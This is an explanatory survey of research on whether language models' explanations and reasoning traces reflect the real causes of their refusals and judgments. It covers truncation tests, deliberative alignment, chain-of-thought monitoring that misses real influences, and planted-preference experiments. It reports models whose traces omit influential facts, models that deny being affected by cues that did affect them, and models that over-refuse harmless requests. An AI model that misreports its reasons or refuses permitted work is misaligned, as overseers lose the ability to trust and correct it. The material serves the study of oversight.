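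### Explanations that track changing behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so its explanations might describe an earlier version of the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* with Qwen3-8B on three tasks, one of which concerned refusals.

In the refusal task, a short instruction told the model something about the user, such as that they were a certified sex-education teacher or an assistant at a children's homework program. The model then had to say how its response would change without that information. Guo and colleagues took the correct answers from the original model's behaviour with and without the instruction. They trained the model on those answers while penalising changes in its ordinary behaviour, but that behaviour still shifted somewhat.

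After training, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, which had supplied the training answers. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the new one in 63% of cases on the refusal task, 79% on multiple-choice questions with hints and 82% on judgments of personal conflicts. When training did not penalise changes in behaviour, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. Without this training, the original model gave correct explanations only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt.

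On the multiple-choice task, the researchers also looked for a link inside the model between its answers and its explanations. They copied activations between prompts and measured the effect on each. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the trained model and 0.20 in the original. This is stronger evidence than accurate predictions alone because it suggests that the explanation came to depend on much of the same computation as the answer. Guo and colleagues did not report the same test for refusals.

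The refusal result was the weakest of the three, and the training data help explain why. Qwen3-8B usually made the same decision whoever the user was. It refused almost every adversarial request, for instance, so the correct explanation was nearly always that changing the information about the user would make no difference. Such a change extremely rarely turned an answer into a refusal, and the trained model never learned to predict when it would. The model could therefore score well on most requests but miss the cases in which the user's role decided the outcome.

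This problem affects judgments more than rules. If a single rule settles a request no matter who is asking, a model can easily learn to say "my answer would not change", and it will be correct. To learn to explain its decision about the nurse, a model would need many examples in which the person's stated profession changed the outcome and many similar ones in which it didn't. Researchers would have to search for such requests, because ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts contain too few of them.

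## Written reasoning tested by cutting it short

A reasoning trace differs from other self-reports because the model writes it before responding. The trace then becomes part of the model's input, so it can help cause the verdict as well as describe it. An experimenter can therefore alter the trace and see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a model writes ten sentences of reasoning about the nurse's question and then refuses. Four experiments test how far the refusal depended on those sentences:

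- Truncation: cut the trace after three sentences and make the model respond at once. If it already refuses, it didn't need the other seven to reach that verdict.
- Resampling: keep the first three sentences and have the model write the rest again many times. If some versions end in a refusal and others in an answer, the first three sentences had not settled the matter.
- Inserting an error: change the third sentence to state, falsely, that the hospital has confirmed the nurse's identity, and let the model continue. If it now answers, the text of the trace affects what follows.
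- No trace: make the model respond without reasoning and compare the verdicts.

Truncation removes information along with reasoning, as *CRoS* (2026) points out, so an answer may change only because the model had less information. In its experiments, models trained with rewards based on two truncation tests wrote traces of about 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under an ordinary reward for correct answers, and fewer of their steps were informative. Their answers may have become easier to change because they were closer to guesses. A verdict that stays the same after truncation is also ambiguous. It may have had a second cause, just as a model can still refuse after one internal feature is removed because another takes over.

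### Reasoning over a written policy

Some developers train models to reason about safety rules before responding. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method of that name, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Add the relevant safety policy to the model's instructions, collect its reasoning and responses to safety-related requests, and then delete the policy from these examples. A reward model with access to the policy filters them.
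3. Fine-tune the model on the examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

In a published example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that would keep the police from tracing a pornographic website. In its trace, the model decodes the message, identifies an attempt to evade the police, consults the policy on illicit behaviour and concludes that it must refuse. This analysis may not have caused the refusal, even though it reads like an ideal explanation, because fine-tuning teaches the model to produce both without guaranteeing that one causes the other.

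Checking the trace against the policy doesn't show whether it gives the model's actual reason for a decision. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) used an AI grader to score traces from 1 to 5 for "faithfulness" to five written policies. Traces that several model agents drafted together averaged 4.27, and traces from a single model averaged 3.85. These scores help in choosing training data, but they measure agreement with a policy. A model that refused the nurse purely because of the word "overdose" could still write a policy analysis that scores 5.

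Models can also learn to write safety reasoning without becoming reliably safe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six smaller models on policy-based reasoning from larger ones. The smaller models still gave harmful responses to some requests, and those responses also tended to include reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight responses per request, many of the requests that had produced a harmful response got a safe one more than half the time. The activations behind harmful responses also stayed closer to those of the original model, which suggests that its old behaviour persisted after training.

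### Verdicts that form early

The most detailed test of reasoning about refusals is in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026). They tested four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful requests and between 2,885 and 6,750 harmless ones. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final response was a refusal.

First, the researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse or comply from its activations at the first token of the trace. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and compliances equal weight, was 76% to 88%. A classifier that saw only the first token's text did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose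 sharply near its end.

Second, they measured how much the outcome could still vary after part of the trace. For each request they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. If q is the share of those responses that are refusals, then

Continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

When half the responses are refusals, q is 0.5 and the variance is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. When 95% are refusals, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. The variance for eight coin flips would average 0.875 instead of 1, because small samples often split unevenly. All four models scored below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace, and even lower at later cuts.

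The average of this measure doesn't show how uncertainty is distributed across traces. An average of 0.19 could mean that every trace had a 95% chance of one outcome, or that 81% of traces had a certain outcome and the other 19% had a 50% chance of either outcome. The measure also doesn't show whether the outcome changes between cuts. A model that always refused after a fifth of its trace and always complied after the whole trace would score zero both times.

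In other tests, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each request with reasoning turned on and 32 with it turned off, then compared the outcomes. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Reasoning made three of the models more compliant with both, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both.

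The last test looked at apparent deliberation. Three AI annotators judged that the text in 15% to 34% of traces swung at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. For example, a trace might accept the nurse's claim and then raise the possibility that a person in crisis was making it. The researchers cut each trace just before and just after every swing and sampled 100 responses from each cut. About 74% of the swings began when at least 95% of responses already had the same outcome. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always moved it in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does occur in traces, but rarely.

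Ri and colleagues caution that an early decision is not in itself a failure, because some requests are clear enough to decide at once. Their results suggest that clear requests explain only some of the early decisions. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful requests and GPT-OSS-20B refused 45% of the harmless ones, so the models must have decided many requests early and wrongly. Forcing them to reason past their natural stopping point made little difference. The study covers only moderately sized models, and larger ones may behave differently.

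### The influence of an opening sentence

A verdict that forms early can still depend on the reasoning trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful and borderline requests to four open reasoning models. They sampled five traces for each request and five responses from each trace. Responses from the same trace agreed more closely than responses from different traces for the same request, so the traces must have affected the responses.

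The researchers then chose 32 requests per model for which the choice of trace determined the outcome, and resampled after each successive sentence of the trace. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied or refused. Given a request for how to commit identity theft, the model complied almost every time when the trace began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused all 15 times when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also trained on R1's traces.

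In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome developed more gradually. This is some evidence that such training makes more of the trace influence the outcome, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers selected requests on which the trace was already known to matter.

These findings are compatible with the first-token probe's success. If two traces for the same request both begin with "Okay", the model's activations at that token are identical, so the probe must give both the same score even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. The probe can identify requests that a model tends to refuse, but the sentences after the first token determine the outcome in close cases.

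A probe on the first token of a refusal trace may also be detecting how the trace is about to open rather than a verdict. In some models, the opening strongly affects the outcome. Han, Kim and Jeon (*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, 2026) trained probes on activations in a puzzle task, just before a trace named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. In another model, with a different task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate.

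Ri and colleagues provide more evidence that a trace's opening affects the verdict. When they tested a method that starts each trace with "Let's think about safety first", Olmo's compliance with harmful requests fell from 71% to 31%. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21% to 49%, and its traces contained fewer swings. The added words changed many verdicts but did not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

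A trace can thus cause a verdict even when its stated reasons do not. An overseer reading the identity-theft traces would look for an argument about harm and would probably overlook the difference between "I'm trying to figure out" and "someone is asking me".

### Reasoning on harder tasks

Outside refusals, the role of a reasoning trace depends strongly on how difficult the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using probes, forced early answers and another model that read the trace. On general-knowledge questions, the probes and forced answers revealed the final answer near the start of the trace, well before the other model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the models were working out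 the answer as they wrote. The difference between the two kinds of question was larger in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS-120B.

Reasoning traces often continue after the answer is settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models typically move to a stable answer in a single step, and that stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied nine open models and reports a similar mismatch between when an answer forms and when it appears in the trace.

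Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of difficulty by inserting errors. They took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model sometimes ignored or corrected the error and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model.

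| Task | Normal accuracy | Altered traces that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multi-subject exam questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The three tasks did not all use the same kinds of error, so Jia and Mu also compared results for the same kinds of error. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. For misleading statements, the figures were 6.5% and 18.6%. Among the exam subjects, which shared one format and one set of errors, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

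The gradient may be less steep than the table suggests. Human annotators found that the automatic scoring had counted too many wrong answers on the hard reasoning problems. In a random sample, they put the rate for those problems at 24%, compared with 15% for exam questions and 0% for grade-school maths. The pattern was also weaker in a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, where the three rates were 5%, 3% and 17%. The test also doesn't show whether a trace describes the model's internal computation. A model that ignores an inserted error may have internally computed the same correct steps it originally wrote.

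If refusals followed the same pattern, traces would matter least for rule-following decisions and most for multi-step judgments. Jia and Mu did not test refusals, and the pattern may not carry over. A model can rarely get the result of a long calculation without intermediate steps, but it can always refuse or comply without them, even when the request calls for careful judgment. Models often got the requests used by Ri and colleagues wrong, but that difficulty evidently did not make them depend on their later reasoning.

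### When the reasoning is necessary

The link with difficulty supports a hopeful argument about oversight from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They argue that on an easy task a trace may only rationalise an answer the model has already computed, but on a sufficiently hard task the model has to write out some of its reasoning, where an overseer can read it.

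Emmons and colleagues scored traces from five reasoning models on difficult problems the models had solved. Legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, averaged 97% to 99.9% of the maximum. Coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer, averaged 95% to 99%. They distinguish both from faithfulness, since a trace can contain enough reasoning to justify an answer and still omit something that influenced the answer.

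That happened in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without one. They chose tasks with many possible answers so that guessing would rarely succeed: diagnosing one of 10 thyroid conditions, diagnosing one of 48 diseases from an interview, and identifying which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in.

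To measure the influence of a fact, such as a patient's sex, they deleted it from the case and sampled up to 2,000 traces with the fact and 2,000 without it. The minimum share of correct answers that the fact influenced is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. If a model is right 50% of the time when it has the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, R is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. An honest set of traces should then cite sex as a reason in at least 20% of the correct answers. An AI judge counted a fact as cited only if the trace used it in the reasoning, because models often restate every detail of a case before they begin.

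On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers that required a trace, and a record field about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never cited either as a reason. In the interview task, they also rarely cited sex or age as reasons.

Sex and the thyroxine field seem to have influenced the diagnosis mostly through the written reasoning. Both changed what the model wrote, but the text did not identify them as reasons. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead needed the trace for other parts of the diagnosis and took account of sex separately at the end. They took traces written without one of these facts, found the point where the answer had settled, added the fact to the case and made the model answer from the unchanged trace. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine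 field.

Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of how much a model needs its reasoning trace. At the first level, the model may not need a trace at all. At the second, it needs one to reach the answer, and at the third, it needs one to process the particular fact that an overseer cares about. At the fourth, it must devote a run of consecutive steps mainly to that fact. They found omissions at the first three levels and suggest that traces may become reliable at the fourth if the run is long enough. Their experiments used ordinary prediction tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. They can show that a set of traces omits an influence, but they can't identify which individual traces omit it.

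The same method could test a refusal. An overseer could remove the nurse's statement of her profession, sample many traces with and without it, and compare the change in refusals with how often the traces cite her profession as a reason. Suppose the model answers 50% of the time when she says she is a nurse and 30% of the time when she doesn't. Her profession must have influenced at least 40% of the answers she gets when she mentions it. If only 2% of the traces for those answers cite it, many of them omit a real cause, however closely they follow the written policy.

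## Judgments whose real influences are known

Cutting a reasoning trace short can show whether a verdict depended on the trace, but not whether the stated reasons were the real ones. To check the reasons, an overseer needs independent knowledge of what influenced the decision. Researchers can create the influence themselves by training a model to have particular preferences, adding a remark to its prompt, or giving it a task in which a formula fixes the decision. They then compare the model's stated reasons with the influence they set or measured.

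The influence should also be hard to guess. A model that says it refused the nurse because overdoses are dangerous may only be giving the reason anyone would expect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed how easily guessing can pass for self-knowledge. In earlier experiments, models had predicted labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did at least as well. When they made the labels arbitrary, so that the subject of the text no longer revealed them, the models did little better than always naming the more common label.

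### Planted preferences

Random preferences rule out this kind of guessing. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character took the option with the higher score:

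Score = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value for that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area scores 80 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.8 = 48. One with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 37, so Macbeth chooses the first.

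The models were trained on 50 choices per character but were never shown the weights. Training might not have planted the weights exactly, so the researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model actually used. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 to 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice and report how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

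| Reports compared with the weights actually used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense explains almost none of the accuracy. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half. The result is close to 0.80, the highest correlation they know of in studies of people.

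Training on reports also helped with preferences that nobody had planted. For choices by 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's unplanted preferences probably resemble ordinary ones and are easier to guess.

An overseer could use such reports to choose which considerations to test first. They are too rough to show which of two similar considerations mattered more, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.74 for 55%. Plunkett and colleagues also averaged ten reports per character and estimated the actual weights from 50 choices, so the results describe tendencies and don't show that a model can identify what decided a single choice.

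They also don't show how the models produced the reports. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that planting a preference may also have made the models inclined to describe it correctly. Singh and colleagues credit the study's controls but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge instead of from monitoring the decision as it happens. This matters to an overseer because a model relying on stored knowledge could correctly describe how it usually treats nurses but miss the effect of an unusual remark in today's request.

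A model can also learn a behaviour without being able to describe it. In the coin experiments by Pres and colleagues, a model learned to produce series of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own planted bias. It never saw the bias stated for half the coins. On 40 of these, its stated biases predicted its own flips worse than assigning every coin the average would have (an R² of −0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 matches the average). The researchers then rewarded the model when its stated bias fitted its flips, which raised R² to 0.65. On ten coins left out of this training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. R² is a stricter test than correlation, which would still be perfect if a model reported every weight at half its true size.

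### A stated rule in poker

Overseers usually want to know whether one particular decision followed from the reasons given for it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, made this checkable by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker. Two numbers matter. Equity is a player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the price of staying in, as a share of the pot after paying it. A player who must pay 20 chips to stay in a 100-chip pot has pot odds of 20 / 120 = 0.167. The prompt gave the models a rule:

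- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise call, which means matching the current bet.

The model wrote its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate labelled lines, then gave its action in a form the game could execute. Wang could therefore check the equity against simulated hands, the decision against the rule, and the action against the decision.

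The models' actions rarely contradicted their stated decisions. When Wang read the decision from a labelled line, the two disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A program that searched the models' free text for phrases such as "should raise" found rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program took the last matching phrase as the decision, but that phrase was often an option the model had mentioned only in passing. An overseer who wants to count contradictions should therefore ask for the decision on its own line. The low rates are only weak evidence that agents do what they say, because the action came straight after the decision in the same response and the model mostly just had to copy it.

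Decisions departed from the rule much more often. Wang calculated a reference action from simulated hands, and Haiku's decisions matched it 62.1% of the time. The table sorts the errors in which all the labelled lines were readable.

| Source of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
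| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one published case, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise when equity was above 0.217, the pot odds plus 0.05. Haiku called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents.

Anyone who relied on the rule Haiku had just written would have predicted the wrong action. The added explanation is more useful because it includes a consideration that the rule omits. The explanation might also be good poker strategy, since the rule is crude. Haiku's restatement of the rule was not strong evidence of how Haiku decides, because the rule came from the prompt.

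Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% erred toward caution, usually with a call or a fold where the rule required a raise. Wang argues that hedging overrode the rule, since poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. The rule may account for part of the imbalance. When there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05, so almost every departure from it looks cautious.

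Wang found better evidence for hedging by telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions. Overseers could test refusals in a similar way by telling a model to apply its written policy literally and noting which verdicts change. Those verdicts probably depended on something besides the policy's wording.

In another comparison, models whose prompts contained a decision rule played no closer to the reference than models without one. Wang takes this as a sign that models don't reliably follow a rule they are given. But that version of the rule allowed either a call or a raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the scoring usually required a raise, so a model could follow the rule and still lose marks.

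### Nudges on factual and moral questions

In poker, the departure from the rule was visible in the text. An outside influence can be harder to spot, because it may change the reasoning itself. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested such influences on nine models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. Each question had two options, and a note above it claimed, without giving any arguments, that experts or most people favoured one of them.

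To see how the notes worked, the researchers sampled 500 short reasoning traces in which a model had given the right answer without a note and then switched to the wrong one that the note recommended. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the traces:

| What happened in the trace | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, but the answer followed the note | 34.8% | 16.0% |
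| The note's influence entered the reasoning | 62.8% | 81.6% |

In one factual case, the trace included the correct fact that turning up the volume changes a sound wave's amplitude and not its frequency. It also included the conclusion that option B was wrong, but the answer given was B. In a moral case, the reasoning in the trace was that staying up late to help a boss is morally acceptable because it is commonly accepted at work. This reasoning used the claimed majority view as a premise without mentioning the note.

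Checking whether the answer follows from the reasoning would catch about a third of these factual failures but only a sixth of the moral ones. To catch the rest, an overseer has to question the premises and compare them with what the prompt suggested. For example, if the nurse's message says that most hospitals share overdose figures freely, and the model's reasoning includes this claim as an established fact, the conclusion may follow logically even though nobody checked the claim.

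The contrast between the two kinds of question is less certain than it looks in the table. Before any nudge, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Where a label is doubtful, a trace that argues for the other side may be counted as flawed when it only expresses a different opinion. The prompt also limited reasoning to one or two sentences, which makes it hard to tell a sound argument from a bad one.

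The same problem affects the study's main result. On factual questions, helpful notes corrected 40.2% of wrong answers, while misleading notes overturned 31.8% of right ones. On moral questions the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, which Kim and Flanigan describe as blindness to the direction of the pressure. But if a model's moral answers match the labels only by chance, its "right" and "wrong" answers hardly differ, so we should expect similar rates.

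Comparing only confident answers depends less on the labels. When a model had given its answer a probability above 90%, misleading notes changed that answer 41.2% of the time on moral questions and 19.3% of the time on factual ones. Kim and Flanigan could measure this in seven of the models and call the analysis exploratory.

Misleading notes overturned 50.7% of the models' correct moral answers when the prompt asked for brief reasoning and told the models to ignore irrelevant social noise, up from 37.1% without those instructions. In a further test on GPT-4o, notes that cited experts on moral questions overturned 32% of correct answers when the reasoning had a length limit and 56% when it did not. A longer explanation therefore does not by itself indicate more independent judgment.

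### Hidden influences on triage

Triage, or deciding who gets help first, often combines an explicit rule with judgment, as many safety decisions do. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to rate the urgency of children's emergency cases on a five-level scale. They added one detail, such as a lack of insurance or the need for an interpreter, and left the symptoms unchanged. The prompt listed most such details as invalid grounds for a rating.

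The basic version of Qwen2.5-7B still changed 16.0% of its ratings, and a version that the researchers had trained on triage cases changed 5.3%. The models always produced their most probable output, so random sampling cannot explain the changes. The researchers collected ratings without reasons, so the study shows that the ratings were influenced, not that the models misreported the influence. But a reason such as "stable, but likely to need two or more resources" would justify a middle rating equally well whether or not insurance had affected it, so an overseer would have to run the case again without the insurance detail to find out.

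Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models about influences on their choices. In their main task, a model chose which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old ones. The researchers added a cue favouring one group, then reversed it to favour the other. Cues included survey results, the user's preference and sets of example answers. On average, a cue moved the choice rate by 15 percentage points, whereas repeating the test without cues moved it by about 1 point.

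About 18% of the significant effects were backfires, in which choices moved away from the group the cue favoured. The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both with reasoning turned off, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had succeeded. They asked this about the triage task and about BBQ, a set of questions on social bias. In 78% of 5,200 trials from conditions with significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. GPT-5.2 accounted for 5,100 of the 5,200 trials. In the other 100, DeepSeek said 92% of the time that the cue had affected it.

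Blandfort and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 recognised the cues but not its own reaction to them. The 78% figure alone isn't enough to establish this, because a cue can shift the overall rate without affecting most individual choices. For example, GPT-5.2 saved the young in 57.2% of trials without a cue and in 69.9% when the user preferred to save the old. The cue may have changed only about 13 choices in every 100, in which case the model could truthfully deny an effect on the other 87. Some denials must be false only if the shares of denials and changed choices add up to more than 100%. GPT-5.2 denied an effect in 83% of its triage backfire trials, so in a case like this one every denial could be true.

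On BBQ, GPT-5.2 denied that cues had affected its choices in 21% of trials where they had moved those choices in the intended direction, and in 75% of trials where they had moved them the opposite way. Unless the opposite effects were much smaller, the model was worse at reporting them. An overseer should therefore not treat "I noticed the suggestion and ignored it" as evidence that the suggestion had no effect.

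Reasoning traces gave some indication of a cue's effect. Effects tended to be larger when the model wrote in its trace that it would follow the cue, and the median effect was zero when it rejected the cue there. But some cues that the model never mentioned in its traces strongly affected particular choices. Each of these effects was estimated from about eight responses per condition, so some could be due to chance.

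In the triage task, turning reasoning on also weakened the effect of social pressure, such as a user's preference, by about 65% and more than tripled the effect of example answers. In their reasoning traces, the models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. An overseer reviewing such a decision should check the prompt for example answers as well as overt pressure.

Some influences on a model's judgments could never appear in a sensible explanation. For example, adding an incorrect sum to the prompt made GPT-5.2 about 11% less likely to save the poor over the rich, even with reasoning turned on.

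A small pilot used more realistic settings. GPT-5.2, without reasoning, had to decide which patients to treat first after a disaster, and it chose those arriving by private ambulance 53% of the time. When the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat these patients first, the figure fell to 12%. This cue must have changed at least 41% of the choices. If the model had denied an effect as often as it did in the main triage task, at least 24% of its answers would have been false.

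### From purchases and games to refusals

Choosing a condo and judging a risky request both involve trading several considerations against one another. In the condo task, each attribute has the same weight whatever the others are, but in the nurse's case, the weight of her profession depends on the other considerations. A single weight for her profession, like a single score for a word, could therefore be correct on average across deployments but wrong in each one.

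Poker is closer to applying a written policy, but its rule needs only two numbers. A safety policy depends on terms such as "credible" and "serious harm", and a verdict that seems to break the policy may come from a different reading of those terms. An overseer therefore could not count misapplications as cleanly as Wang did. Pres and colleagues met this difficulty when they moved from coins to refusals. They could score a stated bias with a formula, but they needed AI jurors to score a stated refusal rule. The triage choices are also simpler than real requests, because the model had to pick one of two options and could not decline, give a partial answer or escalate.

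Refusals may also be harder to explain accurately than purchases, because training shapes the reasons that models give for refusing. To test this with the planted-preference method, researchers could train a model to give randomly chosen weights to a user's profession, the deployment and the severity of the harm when deciding whether to refuse, then ask it to report those weights. This would also avoid a problem in Guo and colleagues' study, where a user's stated role rarely changed the decision. Accurate reports would still leave some doubt about explanations of ordinary refusals, because a preference planted with a few dozen examples may be easier to report than one that emerged gradually from the model's whole training.

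## Reasons given with moderation, grading and screening verdicts

Online platforms, employers and public agencies can use language models to apply written rules to posts, job applications and benefit claims. The model typically gives a verdict and a rationale of two or three sentences, sometimes quoting the policy. Suppose a moderation model removes a comment that calls a politician a clown, explains that the comment is insulting, and quotes a rule against disrespectful language. An overseer can easily confirm that the rule exists and, with some judgment, that it fits the comment. As with a reasoning trace that follows a written policy, these checks don't show that the model removed the comment because of the rule.

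*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) audits whether a hiring system's reasons are consistent with the résumé, and acknowledges that this doesn't establish whether they represent the model's internal computation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It can be incomplete, omitting something that influenced the verdict, or unsound, citing something that didn't. Reasons that are consistent with the résumé can still have either fault.

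### Quoted policy clauses

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching models the policy of Bluesky, a social network. One prompt contained the written rules. The other contained a short definition of each label and ten past decisions for each. The researchers labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and measured F1 scores, which drop with false alarms and missed violations and are 1 for a perfect system. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.60 with the rules and 0.59 with the definitions and past decisions. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22.

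A model can therefore perform equally well without the detailed clauses it would quote if it had them. Varying how much of the written policy the prompt contained also left 95% to 96% of predictions unchanged, so the verdict on most posts did not depend on the detailed rules. The figure might be lower for contested posts, because many of those tested were harmless on any reading, and the detailed rules did roughly halve the share of posts that models flagged.

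The researchers also asked for quotations, using 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. They asked only after the model had given its verdict, and told it to justify its conclusion without describing its reasoning or any alternatives. Of the policy's 177 rules, Gemma 4 never cited 50% and Qwen3.5 never cited 48%. Some of these rules concern matters such as spam and copyright, which probably arose rarely in these posts. The two models tended to cite the same rules when they gave a post the same label, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation counts, compared with 0.58 when their labels differed. We would expect this pattern if the cited rules had determined the verdicts, but also if each model had picked a label first and then selected a rule to match it.

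Changing the policy is a better test. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, CoPE, on many versions of each policy, from permissive to strict, so that the same post broke some versions and complied with others. A model that relied on a general sense of what looks offensive would get many of these cases wrong. On posts and policy versions it had not seen in training, CoPE had an F1 score of 0.91 for hate speech. It answers with a single token and gives no reason, but the evidence that its verdicts depend on the policy's wording is better than the evidence for the verdicts with quotations. To learn which clause decided a particular case, an overseer would still have to change the clauses and run the case again.

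### Clauses that need interpretation

CoPE's training method works only with clear policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues revised each policy until two differently worded versions produced nearly the same labels (an F1 of more than 0.9), and they excluded clauses that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. The model still scored only 0.73 on harassment, its lowest score. The researchers don't know whether harassment is inherently harder or their data were inconsistent.

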